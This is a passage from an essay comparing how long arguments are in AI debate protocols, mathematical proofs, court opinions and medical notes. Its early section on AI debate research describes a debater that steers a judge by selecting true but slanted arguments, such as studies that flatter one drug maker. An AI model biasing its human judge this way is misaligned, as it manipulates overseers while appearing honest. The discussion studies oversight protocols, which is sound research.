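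If each study's support rested on 99 further claims in the same way, making three levels in all, the bottom level would contain 970,299 claims. A single run of the procedure would have at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion. After 293 runs, each with one human judgement, the chance would be at least 99 per cent.

The guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only an average over many questions. Li and colleagues also proved that it can't be improved much. In any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, which can be questioned but not looked inside, Bob and the judge together have to consult human judgement, or Bob's predictions of it, on the order of *ρ*^*d* times for an argument with *d* levels.

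The lower bound limits how much the new procedures can help with long chains of reasoning. In the chain of 1,048,576 steps, each claim splits into two halves that must both be right, so *ρ* is 2 at each of 20 levels. That makes *ρ*^*d* 1,048,576, the same as the number of steps, so the procedures save nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence, such as those in empirical science and law. But law seems to be a mixed case, because several witnesses may support the same fact, while a claim for breach of contract fails if any required element does.

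### Mistaken judges, training and side effects

The 293 runs assume that the judge never errs. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions a single AI system and sometimes gets a check wrong. The person accepts a claim once it passes enough checks and rejects it as soon as it fails one. Each extra check lowers the chance of accepting a false claim but raises the chance of rejecting a true one.

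This effect is severe over the 293 runs. If the judge wrongly fails a true claim once in 100 checks, independently each time, a true conclusion passes all 293 only about 5 per cent of the time. She could accept a conclusion that fails a few runs. But if she also wrongly passes a false claim once in 100 checks, a false conclusion would fail about 2.5 per cent of runs and a true one 1 per cent. Telling these apart with 99 per cent reliability would take roughly 1,500 runs.

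Checks that catch more mistakes each time do much better. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking whether a table of numbers is the product of two others. A simple randomized test accepts a wrong product at most half the time, so five tests would all accept it at most once in 32. A judge who wrongly fails 1 check in 100 would still accept a correct product about 95 per cent of the time after five tests. Using assumed figures for how demanding each task is, they find that five tests can meet their targets, but multiplying everything out with the same total effort can't.

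Wrong verdicts can also spoil training. Most of the theory shows that a winning honest strategy exists, while Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask whether debaters could learn it if they don't initially know how the judge decides. They constructed problems on which *k* wrong verdicts force the debaters to give on the order of *d* times *k* wrong answers, where *d* is the number of mistakes they would have made while learning from a perfect judge. If *d* is 10, 100 wrong verdicts could cause roughly 1,000 wrong answers.

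Competition can hinder learning. In another problem constructed by Lechner and colleagues, opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to learn how the judge decides make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues take this as a reason to try training with cooperating systems. Because the problems are artificial, they show that these failures are possible but not that they happen in real training.

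A debater can bias a judge even when the verdict is correct. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a debater can usually win with many different true arguments, and can choose among them for other reasons. If asked whether a drug works, it could cite only sound studies that also make one manufacturer look good. The judge would reach the right answer about the drug but come away with a better opinion of the company. They also show, in a mathematical model of doubly-efficient debate, that such a bias can be too small to affect who wins and still convey a lot over many rounds. Looking for persistent slants across rounds reduces the problem but takes the verifier more work.

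### What the theorems take for granted

All of these results assume that the claim has an argument a person can judge, or at least a series of checks a person can carry out. Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible that a substantial part of what a model knows has such an argument, though perhaps a very long one. They also distinguished knowledge gained by reasoning in steps, which debate is designed for, from knowledge gained by generalising over data. A system that learned to recognise a disease from millions of scans may have no argument to split up.

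The theorems also assume that people judge single steps reliably. In doubly-efficient debate and in the procedure of Li and colleagues, human answers define what is correct, so a mistake that nearly everyone makes counts as correct. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed how to handle judges who are wrong about some questions as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues allow for errors, but their method requires a limit on how often people get each kind of check wrong, and that limit has to come from evidence about people.

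## Page counts of mathematical proofs

Most mathematical proofs appear in papers that a person could read in under an hour. *Scienceography* (2012) found that mathematics papers on arXiv, a free online archive of research, averaged 15 pages and 9,345 words, and that the most common length was around 10 pages. At 240 words a minute, 9,345 words take 39 minutes to read, but mathematicians who referee papers often keep them for months.

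### Ordinary papers

Papers have been getting longer. The American Mathematical Society's *Are math papers getting longer?* (2021) gives the average number of pages per article in three journals:

| Period | *Annals of Mathematics* | *Transactions of the AMS* | *Mathematics of Computation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 22.8 | 16.5 | 9.7 |
| 1980s | 30.6 | 18.7 | 13.6 |
| 2000s | 41.4 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
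| 2020 only | 59.1 | 32.2 | 27.7 |

The growth hasn't always been steady. Papers in the *Transactions* averaged 23.5 pages in the 1940s and then got shorter for two decades. The number of words on a page also varies. On arXiv, pages per paper fell over the years while words per paper rose.

None of these counts separates proofs from introductions, definitions and examples. Nick Trefethen, who raised the question of length with the Society, suggested that a paper could once present just an idea but now also has to explain how the idea connects to other work. If so, some of the extra pages probably make a paper easier to check, at least for outsiders. Trefethen worried that busy people would skim them.

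Longer papers also cite more. *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) found that the number of references per article doubled about every 30 years. In mathematics this happened because articles grew longer, while references per page stayed about the same. A reader who wanted to follow every citation would therefore have a longer article and more cited works to read.

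### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into finite simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. Its original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

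The proof runs to at most about 30 pages per article, which is normal for a good journal. It is enormous, but it also looks unusual because people have added up the lengths of its parts. Most papers depend on earlier papers, which depend on others, and hardly anyone works out the total length.

Even experts misjudged the length of the proof classifying the finite simple groups. Gorenstein (1978), in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, expected at least 5,000 journal pages and thought that perhaps 80 per cent of them already existed. Mathematicians announced the proof in 1983, and for about two decades people could cite the theorem while one large case was still missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied that case in 2004, in 1,221 pages.

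Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a second-generation proof, which collects the argument in one place and uses the fact that the answer is already known. nLab's *classification of finite simple groups*, an entry in a mathematics wiki, gives an estimate of 5,000 pages for the new proof, a third of the original's length. Ten volumes have appeared so far, and Lyons and Solomon were still proving steps for it in *A Reduction Theorem for Simple Groups with e(G) = 3* (2025).

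Axiom, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, finished a formal version of the first-generation proof in October 2026. Its AI agents wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published articles were minor, such as typos and missing conditions, but 34 were serious enough that Axiom had to resolve them separately.

The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to show that no simple group is missing from the list. Its 1986 proof relied on a false claim. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, names the group PSL₂(49) as a counterexample and says that Lyons and Solomon helped with the repair. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, points out that the theorem is still correct.

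Specialists missed a mistake for 40 years in one of the best-known proofs in mathematics. But 34 problems in 15,000 pages is only about one per 440 pages, and none of them invalidated the classification.

### Proofs with calculations too long to do by hand

Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem took 139 pages and more than 1,000 hours of computer time. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read it and soon gave up. As far as they knew, nobody had fully checked even the part meant for human readers. They wrote their own proof instead, in a 43-page paper. It still needs a computer, but it has 633 cases, compared with well over a thousand in Appel and Haken's. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005.

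The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, consisting of several hundred pages of text and several gigabytes of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not check all of the calculations, and an editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy.

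The *Annals* published the proof in 2005 anyway. By then Hales had started work on a formal proof, which he expected to take about 20 years. He and his collaborators finished it in 2014, correcting mistakes they found in the original text, and published it in 2017 in a paper with 22 authors. This larger team used a computer program to remove the doubt that twelve people had left after years of reading, and that one would want removed before relying on the result.

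The longest of these proofs has hardly any text. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

The first half of the answer can be proved with a list of 7,824 colours, which a computer can check against every triple almost instantly. The second half is that no valid colouring exists for 7,825 numbers, which can be coloured in more than 10^2355 ways. The proof rules out nearly all of these in large groups, but it still takes up about 200 terabytes. If each byte is one character, a person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need roughly 260,000 years to read it.

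A program that checks such a proof can be short, because it mostly repeats one operation. Each line of the proof is a simple statement, such as "number 5 is red or number 12 is blue". The program assumes the line is false, works out which other colours follow, and accepts the line if it reaches a contradiction. Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later checked the whole proof with a program they had proved correct. A person then has to trust that program and the translation of the question into logic, and can read both.

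### Two proofs of similar length

In 2024 Dennis Gaitsgory, Sam Raskin and seven colleagues released a proof of the geometric Langlands conjecture, which relates two very different kinds of mathematical object built from a curved surface. The proof fills five papers and more than 800 pages. The papers draw on a two-volume work of nearly 1,000 pages that Gaitsgory and Nick Rozenblyum published in 2017. Few people could read all this quickly, but those who could already knew much of the background, and the field received the proof well.

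The abc conjecture concerns sums *a* + *b* = *c* of whole numbers with no common factor. The conjecture is roughly that if *a* and *b* are divisible by high powers of small primes, *c* usually isn't. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers on it, totalling around 500 pages. They were full of new definitions that he had developed over many years and almost nobody else used.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days with Mochizuki in Kyoto in 2018 and concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper had a gap they could not see how to fill. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by simplifying it. In 2021, a journal based at his institute published the papers, which total about 720 pages, but many number theorists remained unconvinced.

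The two proofs are about equally long, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The abc dispute had narrowed to one corollary, as debate is meant to do, and the experts still disagreed. To judge that corollary, a reader has to know what its terms mean, which requires reading most of the other pages. A short disputed step can therefore have a very long expanded length.

### First proofs and later ones

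Famous long proofs are a poor sample of mathematical proofs. A few dozen became famous for their length, and nobody keeps a list of important results whose proofs turned out to be short. *Digital Mathematics Libraries* (2010) estimated that the whole mathematical literature contains about 3 million items and 100 million pages, and that the average journal article is 20 pages long.

They are also mostly first proofs, and later proofs of the same theorem tend to be shorter. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that equations of the fifth degree have no general formula for their solutions. Most mathematicians ignored his argument, which had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824. Emanuel Lasker published a theorem in algebra in 1905 with a proof of 98 pages, and modern proofs take less than one page.

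Some of this shortening comes from simpler arguments, but some comes from moving steps into definitions and general theorems that students now learn first, which shortens the proof only for people who have already learned that material.

Proofs can also get longer after they first appear. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture, posted in 2002 and 2003, were fairly short but left out many details, and other mathematicians needed several hundred pages to fill them in.

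### The de Bruijn factor

A proof assistant can't rely on a mathematician's training to fill gaps, so the length of a formal proof gives some idea of how much the ordinary one leaves out. The *de Bruijn factor* is the size of a formal proof divided by the size of the informal text it follows. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who developed Automath, an early language for formal mathematics.

De Bruijn estimated that careful ordinary mathematics became 10 or 20 times longer when written in Automath, according to *Univalent Foundations and the UniMath Library* (2017). He thought it more important that this factor stayed constant as a book went on. If it had grown with each chapter, formalizing advanced mathematics would have been hopeless. Later chapters use theorems from earlier ones, and a formal proof can cite a theorem in one line, as a book does.

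Freek Wiedijk measured the factor in several systems and found values of around 4. Formal languages repeat long names and add a lot of spacing, which can distort a comparison of file sizes, so people often compress both files first. *A simplified framework for first-order languages and its formalization in Mizar* (2012) reports a factor of 5.4 before compression and 3.3 after it. The formalization took about half a week per page of the original.

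Other measurements vary a good deal. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) describes a formal version of a 30-page proof of Gödel's two theorems about the limits of formal systems. At 35 lines a page, the original has 1,050 lines. The formal version has 12,400, about 12 times as many. The central part of the first theorem grew from 80 lines to 671, a factor of 8.4.

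Part of the variation comes from how much the original author skipped. *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) gives factors of about 13, 21 and 25 for results from three papers, and explains that these papers omit many intermediate steps.

The length of a formal proof also depends on what the software already has in its library. In *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), the formal proof was slightly shorter than the published proof, even though 53 of the formal proof's 240 lines proved things the published one had left out. Other users had already formalized the background theory, and automatic tools found many of the small steps.

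Axiom's proofs are much longer. Its code for the classification has nearly 2,900 lines per published page. In November 2026 the company also released a formal version of the Stacks Project, an online reference on algebraic geometry. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* gives the length of the original as about 7,500 pages and that of the formal version as 16 million lines, or more than 2,100 lines per page. At 35 lines to a page, the two formal versions are about 82 and 61 times as long as the originals.

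The Stacks Project requires a proof for every theorem and a reference for every step, so it should have few large gaps. Much of the code's length probably comes from the way AI agents write, and some may come from background that the agents had to build themselves. The page counts therefore don't show that mathematicians leave out 98 per cent of the reasoning.

The factor can still give a rough expanded length. Pierre Deligne's 1974 paper proving the last of the Weil conjectures, which concern the number of solutions to certain equations, is about 30 pages. Deligne estimated that the background results it needed took about 2,000 pages. With a factor of 4, the paper alone expands to about 120 pages for someone who knows the background. For someone who knows none of it, the paper and background together expand to about 8,100 pages with the same factor, or more than 24,000 with a factor of 12.

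At a page an hour, that reader would need four working years to read 8,100 pages, while the specialist would need three weeks. These totals are probably too high, because formal text spells out details that no human reader needs and a proof rarely uses every page of its background. But they leave out anything taken for granted in the 2,000 pages.

The formal version of a long proof may give a person more definitions to look at than the original contained. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) compares Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions with its formal version. The original has 12 theorems and propositions, 65 numbered formulas and perhaps 20 definitions. The formal version had about 1,362 declarations shortly before AI completed it. A reader can ignore most of them when checking only whether the theorem is true, but has to compare far more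 to check whether Viazovska's own argument was right.

### How long refereeing takes

Journals record how many weeks a referee keeps a paper, but not how many hours the referee spends on it. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithm Improves Peer Review Process* (2026) cites a survey across many fields in which authors waited an average of 13 weeks for a first response. That wait includes the time an editor takes to find referees and make a decision.

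Peer review is probably slower in mathematics. On SciRev, a site where authors rate journals, three people reported waiting about 20 to 25 weeks for the first round of review at one mathematics journal. The journal rejected all three papers, and one author complained that the referee had missed the paper's main point. Three reports are too few to establish an average, but waits of that length would surprise few mathematicians.

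Very long proofs take years rather than weeks to check. Hales's proof appeared in the *Annals* about seven years after he announced it, and Mochizuki's was published more than eight years after its announcement. Neither period measures the time needed for a complete check, because Hales's referees were not fully certain of his proof and many experts never accepted Mochizuki's.

### Errors in published proofs

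The best-known figure for errors in published mathematics comes from George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley and an unusually careful reader, who wrote 84 reviews of published papers for *Mathematical Reviews*. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) judged that 28 of these reviews, a third, reported an error, meaning a false statement that the author had believed. In 11 of the 84, or 13 per cent, a stated result was wrong and not just its proof.

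Errors also spread from one paper to another. Eight of Bergman's first 51 reviews reported incorrect results, and two of the eight papers had wrong theorems because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors.

Lamport warns that all 84 papers were in Bergman's own specialty and that the line between an error and a slip of the pen is subjective. The rate of a third is much higher than the classification's, which had 34 serious problems in more than 500 articles, or about one for every 15. The two rates aren't really comparable, because Axiom left minor mistakes out of its 34 and specialists had spent decades correcting the classification before any program checked it.

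Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, tried to get a larger sample by having an AI system check tens of thousands of arXiv papers for errors. It flagged between 3.6 and 13.6 per cent of them, depending on the field. These rates deserve little weight. Rivin gives the error rate in category theory as 6.1 per cent in one place and zero in another, and does not report that people checked how often the system was right. The system flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler, but Rivin says it also got the mathematics wrong in four of them.

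Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists errors in mathematical proofs, some of which lasted for years. The *Annals of Mathematics* published a theorem in 1999 that its author withdrew in 2007, no longer knowing whether it was true. Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in 1961 that many people used until Amnon Neeman described a counterexample in 2002. The list can't show how common errors are, because it includes only those that somebody found and reported.

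Bernstein also quotes Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist who turned to proof assistants after finding mistakes in his own work. Voevodsky said that a technical argument is "hardly ever checked in detail" when it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check, and resembles arguments known to be correct.

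## Word counts of court opinions

A court's reasons nearly always get a careful reader, because the losing side wants to find a mistake in them, while a published proof may go years without one. Judges on higher courts usually give their reasons in a written opinion. When several judges hear a case, one of them writes the majority opinion, which explains the court's decision. A judge who disagrees with the result can write a dissent, and one who agrees but has something to add can write a concurrence.

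### The US Supreme Court

*An Empirical Analysis of the Length of U.S. Supreme Court Opinions* (Black and Spriggs, 2008) used a computer script to count the words in 26,715 majority opinions, covering every case the Court decided after oral argument from 1791 to 2005. The counts include footnotes but leave out most references to other cases, because modern opinions often give several references for the same case, which would have exaggerated the growth in length.

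Their counts stop in 2005. ABA Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court Sets Record for Longest Opinions Ever* reports the same two researchers' figures for the term that began in 2009. The most recent full set of counts is in Feldman and Truscott's (2025) *Supreme Court Statpack October Term 2024-2025*, which lists the length of every opinion from that term.

| Period | Median majority opinion (words) | Counts from |
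|---|---|---|
| First 20 years | 763 | Black and Spriggs |
| 1948 | 3,064 | Black and Spriggs |
| 1951 | 2,129 | Black and Spriggs |
| 1969 | 2,530 | Black and Spriggs |
| 1974 | 4,656 | Black and Spriggs |
| 2005 | 4,425 | Black and Spriggs |
| 2009–10 | 4,751 | ABA Journal |
| 2024–25 | about 4,940 | Feldman and Truscott |

Most of the modern growth happened in five years in the early 1970s. Since 2009–10 the median majority opinion has grown by only about 190 words. A difference in method could explain that increase, because Black and Spriggs removed references averaging about 315 words per opinion. It is harder for method to explain the growth in the median whole decision, including concurrences and dissents, from 8,265 words to about 9,950. So the justices now write more, mostly in concurrences and dissents. At 240 words a minute, the median majority opinion takes about 21 minutes to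 read and the median decision about 41.

Opinions in the best-known cases are much longer. The majority opinion in *Dobbs*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, has 35,631 words. SCOTUSblog's *Lengthier opinions and shrinking cohesion* (2022) ranks it third in length since 1946. In *The 107 Longest Supreme Court Cases*, Barton (2026) found only 107 decisions of 85 pages or more among the more than 35,000 in the Court's official reports. The Court issued 15 of them in its first 159 years and 44 in this century. Barton doubts that ordinary Americans or most lawyers will read decisions this long.

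### Short orders and other courts

Some decisions come with almost no reasons. In 2025 the justices heard full argument on whether Oklahoma could fund a religious charter school, split evenly, and left the lower court's ruling in place with a 22-word order.

The Court also rules on emergency applications, such as requests to suspend a government policy during a lawsuit, usually without oral argument and often without explanation. Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, counted 133 such rulings by the full Court in the 2025–26 term, up from around 70 a term about five years earlier. The Court decided 57 argued cases by written opinion that term, according to Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025*. Average opinion lengths therefore leave out most of the full Court's rulings.

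Some state supreme courts write fewer separate opinions than the US Supreme Court. The Texas Supreme Court resolved 110 cases with 143 opinions of all kinds in its 2025–26 term, about 1.3 per case, according to Baker Botts' *By the Numbers*.

Lower courts usually write less. Federal courts of appeals label more than four fifths of their decisions "unpublished", which means they don't bind later courts, and many of these are only a few pages long. The appeals court that handles patents can uphold a ruling with the single word "affirmed". Juries, who decide many of the most serious criminal cases, normally give no reasons.

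France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, traditionally wrote each judgment as one long sentence, often only a page or two. Since 2019 it has used ordinary sentences and explained its important decisions more fully. Even under the old style, one judge prepared a report on the case and an advocate general gave a separate opinion, which together could be far longer than the judgment. French judges probably reasoned about as much as American judges but published less of their reasoning.

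### What makes an opinion longer

Disagreement is one of the clearest causes of longer opinions. Black and Spriggs studied 2,274 opinions from 1969 to 1985 and estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant. They estimated that an opinion would run 3,495 words when the justices' first vote was unanimous and 3,927 when the author had only a bare majority. Each memo in which a member of the majority bargained with the author over the draft added about 100 words.

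More important cases also had longer opinions. Black and Spriggs measured importance by the number of briefs that outside groups filed, and the expected length rose from 3,586 words for an obscure case to 4,637 for a prominent one. Opinions that overruled an earlier decision were about 28 per cent longer, and cases with more legal issues had moderately longer opinions. With these factors combined, the expected length rose from 2,948 words for a routine case to 8,895 for a prominent, complicated one in which a bare majority overruled precedent after a lot of bargaining.

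Once they allowed for the general upward trend, Black and Spriggs found little support for the common view that opinions grew longer because of law clerks, the young lawyers who now write many first drafts.

The 2024–25 counts fit the same pattern. The median majority opinion had about 5,690 words when at least one justice dissented and 4,010 when nobody did. But the longest, a 14,114-word opinion on flavoured e-cigarettes, had no dissent. Length also varies by subject. Feldman's *An opinion is worth at least a thousand words* found that majority opinions between 1951 and 2013 were longest on average in abortion cases, while those in tax cases tended to be short.

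The public rarely sees how a court opinion grows, but someone leaked a February 2022 draft of *Dobbs*, which predates the decision by four months. SCOTUSblog compared the draft with the final opinion and found that the core legal analysis had hardly changed. Most of the added text replied to the dissent and the concurrences.

An opinion's length depends partly on how many people its author had to satisfy or answer. A short unanimous opinion may rest on as long an argument as a contested one but leave out more of the steps because no colleague demanded them.

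### How much the citations leave out

The references that Black and Spriggs removed give a rough idea of an opinion's expanded length. A full reference in their database can list the same case in three series of law reports, which takes about 12 words. If the 315 words removed from the average opinion were all full references like this, the opinion would have about 26 of them. If they were all short references of three words, it would have 105, though many would be repeats.

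The median majority opinion since 1953 has about 4,070 words. A typical 2024–25 opinion and 26 cited opinions total about 111,000 words, which take nearly eight hours to read in full. With 105 different cited cases instead of 26, the total would be about 432,000 words and 30 hours. These totals leave out the cases that the cited opinions cite, the statutes, the lawyers' briefs and the trial record.

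Lawyers can stop much sooner than this, partly because they already know many of the cases. Another reason is that a court can rely on an earlier decision even if its reasoning was poor, whereas a mathematical proof fails if it relies on a false theorem. Lower courts have to follow higher ones, and courts generally follow their own past rulings. A reader who only wants to know whether the judges followed existing law therefore has to check what the earlier court decided, but not whether it was right.

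She also has to check that the earlier decision still counts. Lawyers use services such as *Shepard's Citations*, which lists the later cases that cite a decision and labels each by how it treated that decision, such as "followed", "criticised" or "overruled". This can save her a lot of reading, but she has to trust the editors who chose the labels.

When a court overrules a precedent, it can no longer rely on that precedent's authority and has to argue the point itself. This probably explains some of the extra 28 per cent. In *Dobbs*, 29 of the majority opinion's 108 pages are appendices, which set out old abortion laws so that readers can check the historical claims.

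### What a reader can check

A reader can easily check that a quotation in an opinion is accurate or that a witness said what the judge reports. It's much harder to check a claim that a search was "unreasonable" or that two cases are alike in the ways that matter, because competent judges disagree about such things and nobody has a set of correct answers to check against.

In several cases from the 2024–25 term, the majority and dissent were nearly the same length. In *Perttu v. Richards*, a prisoner's case about the right to a jury, the majority wrote 4,697 words and the dissent 4,713. In a dispute over how the government subsidises telephone and internet service, the main opinions were 10,363 and 10,320 words long. A reader could check every citation on both sides, find no mistakes, and still not know which side was right.

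### Appeals as a check

An appeal works a little like the debates between AI systems described earlier. The losing side studies the whole case and tells a higher court where the mistakes are. The winning side replies, and the judges concentrate on those points, so they don't have to retry the case.

American appeals courts also don't have to agree with a ruling to uphold it. They decide questions of law afresh, but normally accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless those findings are clearly wrong. On matters left to the trial judge's discretion, such as how to manage a trial, they allow a range of acceptable answers. And they may uphold a ruling despite a mistake that didn't affect the result.

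Federal courts of appeals reverse in fewer than 10 per cent of appeals, while the Supreme Court reverses in about 70 per cent of the cases it decides. Neither figure measures how often lower courts are wrong. The Supreme Court chooses nearly all its cases, and tends to take those on which lower courts disagree or that the justices suspect were wrongly decided. Feldman and Truscott counted 3,816 petitions in 2024–25, and the Court decides around 60 argued cases a term. Reversing 70 per cent of 60 cases would mean 42 reversals, about 1 per cent of the petitions, though turning down a petition doesn't mean the lower court was right.

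The mix of cases that are appealed also distorts the low rate in the courts of appeals. People with a right to appeal, especially convicted defendants, often do so even when they have little chance of winning. Other losing parties settle or can't afford to continue, so some wrong decisions never reach a higher court.

Even a reversal shows only that the higher court disagreed. Justice Robert Jackson said in 1953 that if there were a court above the Supreme Court, it would surely overturn many of the Supreme Court's rulings too.

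DNA evidence sometimes provides an independent check on a conviction. Brandon Garrett's 2008 study *Judging Innocence* examined the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA testing cleared after conviction. Courts had issued written decisions on the appeals of 133 of them and had reversed about 14 per cent of those convictions. Appeals mostly deal with whether the trial was fair, not whether the defendant did it, and the study covers only cases in which the system is known to have failed. Still, most of these innocent people stayed in prison after judges and opposing lawyers had gone over their convictions.

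### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

On the traditional view, judges work out what the law requires, and the opinion records their reasoning. The *legal realists*, American lawyers and judges active mainly in the 1920s and 1930s, thought that judges often decide first and find the legal reasons afterwards. One of them, the federal judge Joseph Hutcheson, wrote in 1929 that he thought over a case until he had a hunch about the right result, and then looked for law to support it.

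The Supreme Court's routine partly fits this account. The justices vote soon after oral argument, and one of them then writes the majority opinion. Black and Spriggs describe how that justice revises the draft to keep colleagues' votes. The result may be a compromise that doesn't match any one justice's reasons.

Results can also depend heavily on the judge. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum cases, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88 per cent. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

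Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested the realist view more directly in an experiment published in 2016. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war crimes appeal, and varied the precedent and legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. However, the sample was small, the precedent was weak, and the judges worked alone on unfamiliar law.

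But some evidence suggests that the law settles many results whatever the judges' politics. In 2024–25 no justice dissented in 24 of the 56 cases with signed majority opinions, although presidents of both parties had appointed the justices and the Court mostly takes difficult cases. Judges on federal appeals panels dissent far less often. This agreement doesn't prove that the written reasons are the ones that persuaded the judges. Judges also report that they sometimes change their minds because an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify the result they voted for and couldn't. If they are right, having to give reasons can prevent some bad decisions even when judges start from a hunch.

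An argument can be good even if someone finds it after reaching the conclusion. Mathematicians often guess a theorem before they prove it, and the proof is just as valid. But a well-argued court opinion is much weaker evidence for its conclusion than a proof is, because nobody can correctly prove a false theorem, while a skilled judge can often write a respectable opinion for either side of a hard case.

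## Medical notes and the reasons behind a diagnosis

A doctor's note gives reasons for a decision, as a court opinion does. It also serves as a reminder for the doctor, instructions for other staff, support for the bill and evidence if the patient sues. Most of a note is a list of symptoms, examination findings, test results and medicines. The reasoning is usually in a short part called the assessment, which may be as brief as "probably viral". Anyone checking the diagnosis may still have to read the rest of the note, because it could contain evidence against that diagnosis.

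### The length of notes and records

In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) counted the words in 2.7 million outpatient notes from an academic medical centre in Oregon. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Among notes whose author had also written the patient's previous note, the median share of text repeated word for word from that note rose from 48 to 59 per cent.

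In 2018, staff typed 29 per cent of the text in the average note and copied 15 per cent, while templates supplied the other 56 per cent. At that rate, a 642-word note contains about 190 newly typed words. Templates save time, but they can insert normal findings for an examination the doctor never did, and a reader can't tell this from the note.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) covers everything that doctors, nurses and other staff wrote about adult patients in a Pennsylvania health system over six years, which came to 33 billion words on nearly 2 million patients. Text counted as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words already in the same patient's record. Half of the text was duplicated, and 46 per cent of the duplicates came from a note by a different author. A reader who finds the same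 statement in notes by five people may therefore think that all five checked it, even if four only copied it.

The median patient in Pennsylvania had a record of 4,285 words, which takes about 18 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Emergency doctors face much longer records. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, measured the notes already on file when patients arrived at two emergency departments that share a record system. In 2022 the median was 58,662 words across 359 notes. Nearly one patient in five had a record longer than *Moby-Dick*. The median record takes about four hours to read, but an emergency doctor who sees three new patients an hour has 20 minutes for all the work on each one.

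The two medians differ so much partly because the Pennsylvania study counted each patient once, including people who came in only once. Patterson and colleagues counted the record at every visit, so people who were often ill were counted many times. Their median for 2006 was only 1,735 words, when the electronic system was new and contained very little.

### Notes drafted by AI

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, but it isn't yet clear whether these make notes longer. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which doctors using scribes spent slightly less time on documentation but produced longer notes. In another 2026 study, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, emergency notes averaged 9,442 characters with a scribe and 11,087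 without one. After adjusting for differences such as patient age and urgency, the estimated reduction was 690 characters.

Local habits seem to affect note length more than the software does. A length of 9,442 characters is around 1,600 words, while the final notes in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* had a median of 203 words. The scribe's 248 drafts had a median of 168 words, and doctors added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero. The drafts may have been accurate but incomplete, or the doctors may have noticed omissions more easily than errors.

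### A decision justified in 12 words

The argument for a medical decision can be far shorter than the record. Most people who hurt an ankle haven't broken it, so a doctor has to decide whether an X-ray is worthwhile. Stiell, Greenberg and colleagues (1992), in *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography*, used data on 750 adults to work out which signs predict a fracture. The result, after some refinement, was the Ottawa ankle rules. A patient with pain around the ankle needs an X-ray of it if any of the following is true:

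- It hurts when the doctor presses on the tip or back edge of the bony bump on the inside of the ankle.
- It hurts when the doctor presses on the same parts of the bump on the outside.
- The patient couldn't put weight on the foot just after the injury and still can't take four steps in the emergency department.

Suppose a woman goes to hospital with a twisted ankle, and the doctor who examines her writes, "No tenderness over either ankle bone, walked four steps, no X-ray needed." Another doctor could repeat the whole examination in a minute or two.

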